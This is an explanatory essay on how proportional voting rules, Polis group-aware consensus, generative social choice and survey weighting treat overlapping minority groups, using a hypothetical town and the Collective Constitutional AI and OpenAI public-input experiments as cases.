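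One person can decide whether a group qualifies. In *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences*, Lackner and Skowron (2022) describe 100 voters who elect a committee of three. The same 66 voters support candidates a, b and c, another 33 support d, and one supports e. The most popular committee is a, b and c, but a, b and d is more proportional. Justified representation protects only groups of at least n/k voters, where n is the number of voters and k the number of seats. Here that is 33⅓, so d's supporters are one voter short and the committee may leave them unrepresented. Some researchers use a lower threshold, n/(k + 1), which is 25 here and would protect them.

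A stronger standard, extended justified representation, gives more to larger groups. If at least ℓ × n/k people all approve the same ℓ items, at least one of them must approve at least ℓ items on the list. If each of the town's four cells has its own ten favourite principles, the 60 urban majority-language speakers are entitled to six places, the 20 rural majority-language speakers to two, and each of the other cells to one.

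Proportional approval voting always meets this standard. It picks the list with the highest total score, where each voter adds 1 for the first item on the list that they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. A seventh principle for the 60 would add 60/7, or about 8.6, while a first principle for the ten rural minority-language speakers would add 10.

The guarantee reduces total approvals, which is a drawback if the council values them. The most popular list receives 600 approvals, all from the 60, while a list split six, two, one and one receives 420. Plain justified representation loses fewer approvals, since a list split seven, one, one and one would satisfy it and receive 460. The loss may be smaller on other measures. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) added justified representation to a system that ranks online comments by qualities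 such as civility. On comments about campus protests, this significantly improved representation without lowering the other measures of conversational quality.

### What happens to people in two groups

A resident can belong to many like-minded sets at once without being double counted, as one family of rules shows most clearly. *Robust and Verifiable Proportionality Axioms for Multiwinner Voting* (Brill and Peters, 2023) describes rules that give each voter a budget of k/n and charge a price of 1 for each item, which its supporters pay between them. In the town, everyone has 0.1 to spend, even someone who agrees with five different sets of neighbours. This resembles a split membership weight, except that the division follows from what each person approves and isn't fixed in advance.

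The same mechanism can leave an intersectional need unmet. Suppose all 30 rural residents approve a principle about bus times, all 20 minority-language speakers approve one about answering in their language, and the ten people in both groups also approve the phone interpreter. If supporters share each price equally, the bus principle costs each rural resident 0.033 and the language principle costs each minority-language speaker 0.05. The ten have then spent 0.083 each and have 0.17 left between them, far short of the interpreter's price. Justified representation does not help them either, since they already approve two items on the list.

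That outcome is defensible if the ten care about all three principles equally, because they get two while many residents get one. It is bad if only the interpreter principle would solve their problem, and they cannot say so on an approval ballot. They could, however, approve only the interpreter principle. Support from the other 20 rural residents would be enough to adopt the bus principle, and support from the ten urban minority-language speakers would be enough to adopt the language principle, so all three would be adopted. The ten would therefore do better by hiding what they have in common with their neighbours, which is a poor incentive for a consultation.

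The problem is more extreme when everybody likes an item. If all 100 residents approve "be polite" and the council adopts it, no group can complain under plain justified representation, whatever the other nine principles are. Halpern and colleagues found this problem in real data and removed comments that more than 60% of participants approved, because those comments made the standards trivial to satisfy.

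### Checking every group without listing them

One hundred residents can form about 10³⁰ different groups, too many to check one by one. No known faster method can always check in a reasonable time whether a result satisfies extended justified representation. The standard also gives little protection to groups whose members only partly agree. For example, thirty rural residents can claim three principles only if all thirty approve the same three.

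Brill and Peters propose a stricter standard, EJR+, that deals with both problems. Under EJR+, no unchosen item may have ℓ × n/k or more supporters who each approve fewer than ℓ of the chosen items. The 30 rural residents need to agree on only one unchosen principle to have a claim, and the claim stands until at least some of them approve enough of the chosen principles. To check a list of ten principles out of 50, the council would count the poorly served supporters of each of the 40 rejected principles at ten levels, which makes 400 counts. Unlike the search for unfairly treated groups that Kearns and colleagues studied, this check needs no list of attributes, because the unchosen principles identify the groups.

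In simulations with 100 voters and 50 candidates, Brill and Peters found that a randomly drawn committee of ten often met the older standards. EJR+ was almost always much harder to meet by chance. Some committee always satisfies it, though, and a simple greedy procedure finds one. *Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities* (2026) extends the approach to voters who value items by different amounts, which approval ballots do not record.

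### When each person votes on only a few statements

All these rules assume that everyone has voted on everything. But in a Polis discussion about ride-sharing in Taiwan, participants submitted 197 comments, and the average participant voted on about 10.6 of them, or 5%.

Halpern and colleagues show why a platform can't choose a fair list of comments from each comment's popularity alone. Suppose it must choose two of three comments. Half of the participants approve only the first comment, and the other half approve both the second and the third. Every comment has 50% support, but a fair list must include the first. To work this out, the platform needs to know which comments the same people approve, so some people must vote on at least two of the three.

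A platform that fixes in advance which comments each person will see needs an impractical number of voters. Halpern and colleagues prove that, for some list lengths, the number of voters needed grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of comments, so doubling the comments would multiply the voters needed by about 2,000. If the platform chooses what to show each newcomer based on earlier votes, the number of voters needed grows only slightly faster than the number of comments.

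They tested this on 13 Polis datasets, filling in missing votes with a prediction method to simulate the process. Each simulated participant voted on 20 comments. In 83% of cases, their best adaptive method reached a score high enough to prove extended justified representation. Choosing the most popular comments fell short of that score in 38% of cases, even with access to every vote. On a mixture of left-leaning and conservative Reddit discussions, about a quarter of users approved of at most one of the ten most popular comments. Proportional approval voting with full information reduced that share to less than a tenth of users.

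A platform can also check a finished list against incomplete votes. *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information* (2021) gives efficient tests of whether a list satisfies justified representation for every way the missing votes could turn out, or only for some. But a comment that arrives when few people remain to vote on it has no protection. Halpern and colleagues suggest a deadline for submissions. In the town, a deadline would disadvantage residents who hear about the consultation last.

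### Statements that nobody proposed

A group can agree on something that isn't on the ballot, so *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write new statements. The model also predicts how each participant would rate them, based on what that person wrote in a survey. The aim is a short list of statements that each express a whole viewpoint.

Their standard, balanced justified representation, matches each of n participants to one of k statements, with an equal number matched to each. A matching violates the standard if at least n/k people would all rate some other statement at least θ but rate their own matched statements below θ. "Be polite" can now represent only its share of the town. Ratings also let the ten rural minority-language speakers show that they like the bus principle but need the interpreter more.

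To choose five statements for 100 people, the procedure works as follows:

1. The model looks for the statement with the highest 20th-best rating, so that 20 people like it as much as possible.
2. The procedure adds that statement to the list and removes the 20 people who rate it highest.
3. It repeats these steps with the remaining 80 people, then 60, until nobody is left.

Fish and colleagues prove that this satisfies their standard against every statement anyone could write, if the model performs both tasks perfectly. The model is imperfect, so they measured its errors. GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two real ratings differed, it ordered them correctly 86.7% of the time.

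They then surveyed 100 US residents about abortion policy and generated five statements. Three clearly favoured abortion rights and one clearly opposed them. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each statement to maximise the average rating. Of the 100 people, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it less than "well".

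Asking GPT-4o directly for five representative statements worked nearly as well, with 78 people in the top two categories and three below "well". The difference was clearer in the search for neglected groups. Fish and colleagues looked for the largest group whose members all rated a statement from the other list at or above a certain level and their own matched statements below it. That group had five members for the new method's list and nine for the direct list. Both were under the threshold of 20, so neither list violated the standard in this test. But the test covered only ten statements, and a violation might involve one that nobody wrote. The average accuracy of the predictions also doesn't show how accurate they were for any small group. A model that predicted the views of rural minority-language speakers poorly could cause the method to neglect them, even though the proof is valid.

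Fish and colleagues recommend letting participants vote on one another's statements as well as the generated ones. Organisers would adopt the generated list only if no participant's statement revealed a violation. This check protects against a biased model as long as somebody in the neglected group writes down what the group wants.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) described the method as the only one so far with provable guarantees of representation. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, made the guarantee weaken gradually as the model's errors grow, instead of failing outright. They also replaced the fixed number of statements with a budget of words. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, a list with one equally long statement for each side satisfies plain justified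 representation but is misleading. Their balanced version of the rule gives the nine people's opinion 90% of the space.

Under this version, a statement of c words needs about c × n/B supporters to get onto a list of B words. If the council allows 100 words, ten residents can secure ten of them, enough for "Offer a phone interpreter to people far from town hall." Four residents could secure "Offer interpreters by phone."

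### Agreeing on a single statement

When the council needs one statement for everybody, it cannot give each group a place on a list. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving groups the power to block statements instead. It uses the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin developed in the early 1980s.

A group T of the n voters blocks statement a if all its members prefer every statement in some set S to a, and

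(share of all possible statements in S) > 1 − |T|/n + ε.

The proportional veto core contains the statements that no group can block. The small allowance ε makes blocking slightly harder, so that at least one statement always remains in the core. Ignoring ε, 30% of voters can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70% of the alternatives to it. With 100 equally likely statements, the ten rural minority-language speakers can block one if all ten prefer at least 91 others to it. The 20 minority-language speakers need only 81 others that all 20 prefer. A group can therefore block a statement that its members agree is among the worst, but it cannot guarantee that the chosen statement includes what it wants. For example, the ten could block a statement that insulted them and still get one that didn't mention interpreters.

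The guarantee covers every subset of voters. Polis also has a score, group-aware consensus, that rewards agreement across groups, but only across the groups it has already found by clustering. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (Blair, Armstrong and colleagues, 2026) looks for the range of opinions where approvals exceed disapprovals by the most, which gives minorities no guarantee.

Chooi and colleagues find an unblocked statement by elimination. They draw a random sample of statements, pick a voter at random, remove that voter's least favourite, and repeat with newly drawn voters until one statement remains. The sample size depends on ε and the desired certainty, not on population size. The proof's formula gives about 10,800 statements for an ε of 0.1 and 95% certainty, but much smaller samples worked in their experiments.

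In those experiments, language models played 100 voters with varied backgrounds and ranked 100 statements on each of six political topics. Each method had access to only 20 voters and 20 statements. The table shows the average ε needed to put the winning statement in the core for the abortion topic. A lower ε is better.

| Method | Mixed voters | Conservative voters |
|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
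| GPT, given only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
| GPT, given descriptions of the 20 voters | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
| Random choice | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

With mixed voters, GPT wrote acceptable statements even without descriptions of them. With conservative voters, it did worse than random choice unless it had their descriptions. A developer that asks a model for "common ground" without consulting anyone may therefore get a statement suited to the population the model assumes, which would disadvantage a community with different views. The evidence is indirect, though, because the voters were simulated and may not rank statements as real people would.

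The Schulze rule, a voting method that compares options in pairs by majority, scored 0.0108 with mixed voters. The Habermas machine, an AI system that drafts group statements for people in a discussion, uses this rule. Chooi and colleagues object that it can override a minority to satisfy a slight majority. If a model produced 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one insult that 51 residents slightly preferred, the insult would win. Under the veto rule, any two residents who objected could block the insult.

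That protection depends on how often the model produces insults. If insults made up a quarter of its statements, the ten could no longer block them, because they would prefer only 75% of statements to any given insult and would need more than 90%. Whoever chooses the source of the statements therefore affects each group's power to block them. Chooi and colleagues say the source must be broadly acceptable to the voters. One of their suggestions is to pick a voter at random and generate a statement from that person's point of view, which at least gives everyone an equal chance of shaping the options.

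### Divided communities, small groups and low turnout

These rules protect people who agree, so a community whose members disagree gets no protection as a community. Suppose six of the ten rural minority-language speakers want a phone interpreter and four want translated forms. With ten principles to choose, neither side reaches the threshold. If six urban minority-language speakers also want translated forms, the four rural speakers who want forms will qualify along with them, but the six who want an interpreter will not.

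Someone who thinks only individuals count may find this correct, since the council would be following what people want instead of inferring it from their labels. Kymlicka's argument about minority cultures supports the opposite view. A minority can be too divided to claim a place on the list and still be worse off than everyone else because the town conducts its business in another language. A generated statement can sometimes help by including something both sides accept, such as help with forms that requires no travel. But seeking wide agreement can also produce vague text. Fish and colleagues matched each person to one statement partly because letting people's claims spread across the whole list would favour vague, inoffensive statements.

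These rules protect a small group only if the list is long enough. A group that makes up a share s of the population needs a list of at least 1/s items, so a group with 1% of the population needs 100. In the abortion study, only groups of a fifth or more had any guarantee. The threshold is especially high for a chatbot's answers, which have to be short. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) uses justified representation to decide which sides of a political issue an AI should present. If an answer has room for three sides, only a group with at least a third of the population is guaranteed one.

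One response is to make the list longer. Boehmer and colleagues note that longer lists can represent more nuanced positions but demand more of the reader. That demand matters less for a document used to train a model, which can process hundreds of principles, although people still need to be able to check it. A longer list also gives each principle less weight. If the interpreter principle is one of 200 and conflicts with another about keeping costs down, its presence on the list doesn't determine what the assistant will do.

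None of these rules corrects for unequal turnout, because n is the number of people who take part. Suppose everyone in town votes except five of the ten rural minority-language speakers. With 95 ballots, the threshold for ten principles is 9.5, so the five who voted have no claim even if they agree completely. Polis participants choose whether to join, so a platform can satisfy the strictest of these standards and still represent only the kind of people who join online discussions.

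Better sampling is the natural remedy, but it can introduce new errors. If the council interviewed ten people from each cell, it would have 40 ballots and a threshold of four. The ten rural minority-language speakers could then claim two principles, twice their share. To prevent this, the council would have to weight the ballots by the size of each cell. It could also use weighting to correct for the five missing voters, by giving double weight to the ballots of the five who took part.

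Both corrections require the council to know where people live and which language they speak. The rule for choosing principles can ignore groups, but the council still needs group information to decide whom to ask and how many residents each ballot stands for. Giving ballots extra weight also assumes that the residents who voted have similar views to those who didn't. If the five who voted were the ones with good internet connections, doubling their ballots would count the other five as agreeing with people who have good connections.

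## What the collective-constitution experiments did with groups

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, recruited 1,002 US adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot using Polis, where people usually decide for themselves whether to join a discussion. *Collective Constitutional AI* reports how the team turned the votes into a constitution, trained a model on it, and compared that model with one trained on Anthropic's own constitution.

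### Who took part and what they wrote

A survey company supplied a sample that was representative of US adults by age, gender, income and geography. The team could not balance the sample by race because the company's tools did not track it. Matching each attribute separately could also leave out particular combinations, such as older rural women on low incomes.

The team invited only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter attracted more spam. It did not expect the filter to bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But plenty of people have heard of a product without discussing it. If the filter excluded most people who were both old and poor, the company could still have filled its age and income quotas with richer old people and younger poor people.

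Participants saw short statements, one at a time, and could agree, disagree or pass. The team wrote the first 21 statements. After voting on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, participants could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as keeping up with current events. This left 275 statements.

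### How Polis puts each voter in one group

Polis turns each person's votes into a row of numbers, with a column for every statement, and replaces missing votes with the average vote on that statement. It then uses principal component analysis, a method for summarising many columns in a few, to place everyone on a two-dimensional map. People who vote alike usually end up near each other.

Next, k-means clustering divides the people on the map into k groups. The algorithm picks k centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Polis considers two to five groups and chooses the number using a score for how well separated the groups are, as *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes. In the 2023 experiment, it chose two groups.

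*Opinion Groups*, published by the Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, defines these groups as sets of participants who tend to agree with each other. Each participant belongs to only one group, which prevents anyone from being counted through two groups but also hides overlaps. Suppose a rural minority-language speaker votes with her rural neighbours on transport and with other minority-language speakers on translation. Polis places her between the two groups on its map and assigns her to the one whose centre is nearer. One different vote might have put her in the other group. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) warns that this kind of clustering can leave some people in a group whose centre is far from their own views.

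### What group-aware consensus rewards

The team ranked the statements by group-aware consensus. For a statement s, this is

GAC(s) = Π P(agree | g, s), multiplied over all opinion groups g,

where P(agree | g, s) is the estimated probability that a random member of group g agrees with s. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* suggests estimating it as

(agreements + 1) / (votes + 2),

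so that a group that has not voted yet starts at one half. Passes count as votes, so passing on a statement lowers its score as much as disagreeing with it.

The ranked list had no obvious stopping point. The team counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also contained 95 ideas, partly because it expected training to go more smoothly with documents of similar length. The effective cut-off was a score of 0.723.

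| Opinion groups | Score if 90% of every group agrees | Agreement needed in every group to reach 0.723 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 85.0% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 89.8% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 92.2% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 93.7% |

At a fixed cut-off, a statement with 90% support in every group passes easily with two groups, barely passes with three and fails with four, even if everyone's votes stay the same.

In the experiment, more groups would also have lowered the cut-off, because the team was filling a list of fixed length. The order of the statements could still have changed. Suppose groups A and B have 500 members each. One statement has 86% support in both groups, so it scores 0.74 (0.86 × 0.86). Another has 98% support in A and 74% in B, so it scores 0.73 (0.98 × 0.74). If Polis splits A into two groups that vote the same way, the first score drops to 0.64 and the second to 0.71, so the second statement now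 ranks higher. This happens because A's support is now counted twice, much as a club in the town could double its votes by splitting in two.

The size of a group also affects how much each member's vote counts. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 100 people, split into groups of 70 and 30, of whom 60 approve a statement. If 60% of each group approves, the statement scores 0.36. If 30 people from each group approve (43% of the larger group and all of the smaller one), it scores 0.43. The score favours equal numbers of supporters from each group, even when the groups differ in size. When both groups have the same approval rate, one vote in the smaller group changes the score 2.3 times as much as one vote in the larger.

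#### Blocking a rule and getting one adopted

Statements needed more than a bare majority to be adopted into the collective constitution, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is only partly right to describe it as a kind of majority rule. With two groups, a statement needed about 85% support in both, or more in one to make up for less in the other. The team left out both a statement that put the common good above individual preferences and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare, because neither had enough support across the groups. The public constitution does not address such questions, so the model has to make the trade-off itself.

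The Computational Democracy Project wants even one small, united group to be able to keep a statement's score low. But this works only if Polis has identified the group. Suppose the town has two opinion groups of 50, one of which includes all ten rural minority-language speakers, and those ten reject a statement that everyone else supports. Ignoring the small adjustment for missing votes, the statement scores 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and passes the 2023 cut-off. If Polis had put the ten in their own group, the score would have been close to zero.

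The ten have even less chance of getting a rule of their own adopted. Unlike selection methods that guarantee like-minded groups a share of the list, group-aware consensus cannot admit a statement that only a minority wants. If the ten approve the phone interpreter statement and everyone else passes, the statement scores close to zero.

Most participants might never see a statement about a need that only a few people have. Polis shows some statements more often than others, using a formula that Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, recovered from its source code. After ten votes, a statement that everyone has agreed with has 121 times the priority of an equally divisive one that everyone has disagreed with, and 14,641 times the priority of one that everyone has passed on. Most residents would pass on a proposal for an interpreter they will never need. If the 2023 experiment kept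 Polis's usual formula, such statements were at a disadvantage before anyone calculated a score.

Needs that few people have can still be included in a public constitution if others sympathise. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* lists 75 principles, one of which favours answers that are accessible and adaptable for people with disabilities. That principle must have had strong support among participants who were not disabled. The list, which was voted on only by people living in the United States, does not include the team's own suggestions that the AI should prioritise marginalised communities and respect non-Western perspectives. Anthropic's own constitution, by contrast, had four principles about audiences outside the West or in poorer countries.

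### Whether different groups would have changed the result

Gelauff collected votes from 119 Polis discussions with at least 100 participants each. Polis had reported the number of opinion groups for 114 of them, of which 85 had two groups and only nine had four or five. But Polis updates its groups continually during a discussion, starting each time from the previous ones, so the result depends partly on the order in which people vote. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number of groups stayed the same in 70 of 112 discussions, rose in 33 and fell in nine. After the recalculation, 27 discussions had four or five groups.

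The new numbers show that the division into two groups may reflect the software's history as much as public opinion, though Gelauff does not claim that they are more accurate. The Computational Democracy Project itself notes that the consensus score can vary significantly with the choice of groups. The votes and calculations from the 2023 experiment are public, so other researchers could test how many of the 75 principles would still be selected with three or four groups.

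The experiment's high level of agreement, with half of its statements scoring 0.70 or more, may not be unusual. In Gelauff's collection, which covers many subjects, 82% of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement. *Collective Constitutional AI* suggests that public participation could transcend partisan divides, but people may tend to write statements that others can easily accept, whatever the subject.

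#### Scoring many divisions instead of one

Blair and colleagues object to relying on a single way of dividing voters into groups. They divide the voters once for each statement, into those who approve of it and those who do not, then score a given statement on every division and average the results. In one version, the score on each division is the lower of the two sides' approval rates.

Suppose the town votes on three other statements. Only the 30 rural residents approve one about buses, only the 20 minority-language speakers approve one about translation, and only the ten people in both groups approve the phone interpreter. Each vote divides the town into two sides. If everyone except those ten supports a new proposal, its approval rate on the less supportive side is 0.67 for the bus vote, 0.50 for the translation vote and 0 for the interpreter vote, an average of 0.39. If the ten opponents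 were instead scattered evenly through the town, the average would be 0.90. With two groups of 50, the group-aware consensus scores are nearly the same, at 0.80 in the first case and 0.81 in the second.

With this method, a person can side with rural residents on one division and with minority-language speakers on the next, without counting twice on either. However, it protects a group only weakly if few statements separate that group from everyone else. Adding 47 more statements that divided the town in ways unrelated to the ten would raise the proposal's average to 0.87. Somebody could also increase the influence of one division by posting the same statement in several wordings. Blair and colleagues suggest giving less weight to platitudes and off-topic statements, but someone would have to decide which statements those are.

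The researchers tested their measures on approval votes from French presidential elections. In 2007, 47% of voters in the data approved of François Bayrou, a centrist. Both new measures ranked him first of 12 candidates, but group-aware consensus ranked him 11th because of how the clustering happened to divide the voters. Its rankings also became unreliable when the researchers hid more than half of the votes. This election test probably exaggerates how badly missing votes affected the constitution. Participants in the 2023 experiment voted on roughly one statement in seven, but that was still about 38 votes each, while a voter who reveals one in seven opinions about 12 candidates has cast only one or two.

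### Merging ideas without discarding people

After choosing the statements, three members of the team merged those that expressed the same idea. For example, ten statements about bias, balance and facts became four, and three about disability became one. In Constitutional AI, the training method the team used, a model compares answers using principles drawn from the list, so an idea that appears in six principles influences training more often than an idea that appears in one. The team didn't want an idea to get extra weight just because several people had submitted it separately. Anthropic was less careful about repetition in its own constitution, which uses the word "harmless" six times.

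Repeating an idea across several principles is double counting, but the extra weight goes to everyone who shares the idea, whatever groups they belong to. If 900 participants want honesty and six principles require it, all 900 benefit. Adding up group memberships would instead give particular people extra weight on every question. The team could fix the repetition by merging the six principles, without changing anyone's votes, whereas a council that has counted a resident twice through two associations has to correct its count of people.

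Merging can also go too far by treating different requests as the same. One of the three disability statements was a request for AI to be accessible, and another was a request for it to be understanding. These needs are different, since a blind user whose screen reader works perfectly may still receive condescending answers. A single principle now covers both, with no more influence on training than the principle that answers should be creative.

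The team merged statements only after Polis had formed the opinion groups. Ten statements about objectivity therefore counted separately when Polis grouped people, which gave attitudes to objectivity more weight in the grouping.

### How the trained model behaved

The team trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The table shows scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, then ratings from people who compared the models' answers.

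| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo points) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness (Elo points) | 0 | 22 |

Only the difference in harmlessness was statistically significant, and barely so. A 22-point gap in Elo, a rating system from chess, corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons.

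The public model was less biased on all nine social dimensions of BBQ, a test that asks questions with too little context to answer and checks whether the model relies on stereotypes. The dimensions were age, disability, gender identity, nationality, physical appearance, race or ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation and socioeconomic status. The reduction was comparatively large for disability, which fits the principle about accessibility.

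On questions from American opinion surveys, however, the public model's answers were two to three percentage points less representative of every political group, from very liberal to very conservative. The team attributes this to the model declining more often to give an opinion, probably because the public constitution stresses impartiality. The same caution might explain part of the improvement on BBQ, where the right response to an ambiguous question is that there is not enough information. Lower bias is welcome either way, but it is not evidence that the model represents any group's views better. The team trained only one model per constitution, so it is unclear how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

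None of these tests covered intersections. BBQ includes questions that combine race with gender and race with socioeconomic status, but the paper reports results only for the nine single dimensions. The survey comparison used political ideology alone. The team also chose not to break down participants' votes by demographic group, both to protect privacy and to avoid claiming to speak for particular groups. It acknowledges that such an analysis could help ensure that marginalised people are represented.

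Even with that analysis, the experiment was too small to show much about intersectional groups. The 275 statements received an average of at most about 139 votes each. A group with 5% of the participants would have cast about seven of those votes. If five of the seven agreed, the group's true rate of agreement could easily be anywhere from a third to nearly 100%.

### OpenAI's survey and CoVal

OpenAI's 19-country survey of August 2025 did not sort participants into opinion groups. Participants agreed about 80% of the time with the model that applied OpenAI's rules, but that average could hide a poorly served minority. If a tenth of participants agreed with the model only half the time, and the rest 83% of the time, the overall figure would still be about 80%. The model had also learned from human preference data, so some of the agreement may reflect that training rather than the text of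 the rules. About a third of participants lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population, so counting participants equally gave US residents far more weight than their share of the world's population.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into amendments. In one, a reasoning model proposed changes and kept those that brought the rules closer to participants' rankings. A change that pleased 90 people and displeased ten could do well on that test. In the other, a researcher read participants' explanations and drafted changes, which a model then checked against those explanations. The researcher noticed that participants would want the assistant to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed. Reading explanations may be the better way to find a need that few people have, because one clear explanation can reveal it. But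 OpenAI says this method will not scale well to more participants, and OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

The CoVal dataset, drawn from the same survey, keeps more of the disagreement. Its full version can count the same idea several times. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, four criteria call for evidence from places that have tried one, so one paragraph about pilot schemes might satisfy all four. The short version merges them into one. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the short version keeps a criterion about gender equality but drops one calling for relevant Islamic context.

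Hitzig and colleagues tested both versions on new answers to 140 of the questions, with 982 participants, 297 of whom had not taken part before. Individual participants preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. When the researchers combined participants' rankings into a single ranking for each question, the full version ordered 75% of pairs correctly and the short version 76%.

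The short version could have dropped a criterion that mattered a great deal to a few people without affecting the result much, because the test measured how well each version predicts the crowd as a whole. Hitzig and colleagues report no results for subgroups. About 17 people rated each question in the original survey, so a cell with 5% of the participants would on average have supplied fewer than one rater per question. Studies of human raters have found that comparing intersections takes far more ratings of each item, or deliberate recruitment from each cell.

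### Newer experiments and current constitutions

The Collective Intelligence Project has since run Global Dialogues, a series of international surveys about AI. Organisers of such surveys can break down the answers by country, age or religion instead of by cluster. Each respondent then belongs to several groups again, and how often a person counts depends on how the organisers combine the results.

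Blair and colleagues explain that organisers on Remesh, another online platform for collecting opinions, typically name the groups in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians, and score a statement by its lowest approval rate in any group. Suppose the town council names four groups (urban, rural, majority-language and minority-language residents), and only the ten rural minority-language speakers reject a statement. Approval is 67% among rural residents, 50% among minority-language speakers and 100% in the other two groups. Multiplying the rates, as Polis does, gives 0.33 and counts the ten people's votes twice, because they lower both the rural and minority-language rates. Taking the lowest rate gives 0.50 and counts their votes only once, but it still would not show that all the opposition came from rural minority-language speakers.

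*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) uses a separate AI agent to interview each participant and then aim to represent that person, so nobody has to be sorted into a group. But the agent sends only four messages, and the last one thanks the participant and promises to represent them. A rural minority-language speaker would have to mention in one of her few replies that she needs a phone interpreter, or the agent would have to guess.

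A constitution that people can revise gives them another chance to raise such needs. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that public bodies developing their own national AI models should repeatedly draft, test, criticise and refine a constitution with the public. Someone whose need the first draft missed could report the failure after trying the model. *Living constitutions* also argues that a public mandate gives these projects a democratic legitimacy that companies lack. But a mandate does not determine how to weigh the public's answers, and a second round using the same consensus score could reject the same minority's request again.

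The leading companies use public input more selectively. Anthropic added the disability principle from the 2023 experiment to the constitution for Claude 3, released in 2024. For its January 2026 constitution, it turned to experts and earlier models. OpenAI reviewed public proposals internally, also considering safety policy, planned product changes and risks that the survey could not reveal, such as large-scale political manipulation. Such a review is reasonable because participants judged single answers and did not see their wider effects. But a proposal's chances then depended on the reviewers' judgment as well as on how many people and groups had supported it.

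## How deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies handle overlapping groups

Participants in the collective-constitution experiments answered without talking to one another. A deliberative poll gives people balanced information and a chance to discuss it before giving their final answers. In a citizens' assembly, randomly chosen members of the public discuss an issue and write recommendations together. The organisers of both want a small number of people to resemble a whole population, so they have to decide which of its groups to represent.

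### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), the goal is to find out what a representative sample of the public would think about an issue if people had the time and resources to consider it more deeply. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe a poll that Meta and Stanford University held in October 2023 on how AI chatbots should behave. In the United States it went as follows:

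1. YouGov, a polling company, surveyed 4,082 adults, of whom 1,357 said they were interested in joining an online discussion.
2. The organisers invited 968 of the 1,357 and kept the other 389 as a control group, who would only answer surveys.
3. Participants could read briefing materials that set out the arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee had vetted these for the organisers.
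4. Over a weekend, participants discussed the proposals by video in small groups. Each group agreed on questions, which experts answered in front of everyone.
5. After the event, 393 participants and 238 members of the control group completed a second survey.

The control group shows how much opinion would have moved anyway. The estimated effect of taking part is

(change among participants) − (change in the control group).

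If support for a proposal rises from 30% to 50% among participants and from 30% to 35% in the control group, the estimated effect of deliberation is 15 points. Researchers cannot use the control group to check whether participants resemble the public, because its members had also said they were interested in taking part. Fewer than one in ten people in the first American survey took part in the discussions. If rural people who work at weekends seldom express interest, both groups will include few of them.

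Each participant fills in one questionnaire and has one weight. A rural woman over 65 therefore counts once in the national result, however many groups she belongs to. She also appears in several subgroup results, but she is double-counted only if someone adds those results together.

### What survey weights can correct

Pollsters weight the answers so that the sample matches known population totals. YouGov used raking, which adjusts the weights to match one total at a time and repeats until all of them match. Suppose 34 of the town's 100 residents answer a survey, and the council rakes their answers to match the town's separate totals for residence and language.

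| Cell | Residents | Respondents | Weight of each respondent | Residents they stand for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban, majority language | 60 | 22 | 2.5 | 55 |
| Rural, majority language | 20 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Urban, minority language | 10 | 6 | 2.5 | 15 |
| Rural, minority language | 10 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The weighted sample has 70 urban and 30 rural residents, and 80 majority-language and 20 minority-language speakers, the same proportions as the town. But rural minority-language speakers have half the weight they should. If all of them want a phone interpreter and nobody else does, the poll will show 5% support instead of 10%.

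More rounds of raking would not help. Raking multiplies each respondent's weight by one factor for their residence and another for their language, which leaves the relationship between the two attributes as it was in the sample. One measure of that relationship is the product of the first and last cells divided by the product of the middle two. It is 3 in the town but 0.73 among the respondents, (22 × 1)/(5 × 6), and it is still 0.73 after weighting, (55 × 5)/(25 × 15).

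The council could instead match the four cells directly, if it knew their sizes. This would remove the bias against rural minority-language speakers, but their only respondent would then have a weight of 10, and if that person changed their mind, the town's result would move by ten percentage points. If that person had not answered, weighting could not have represented the group at all.

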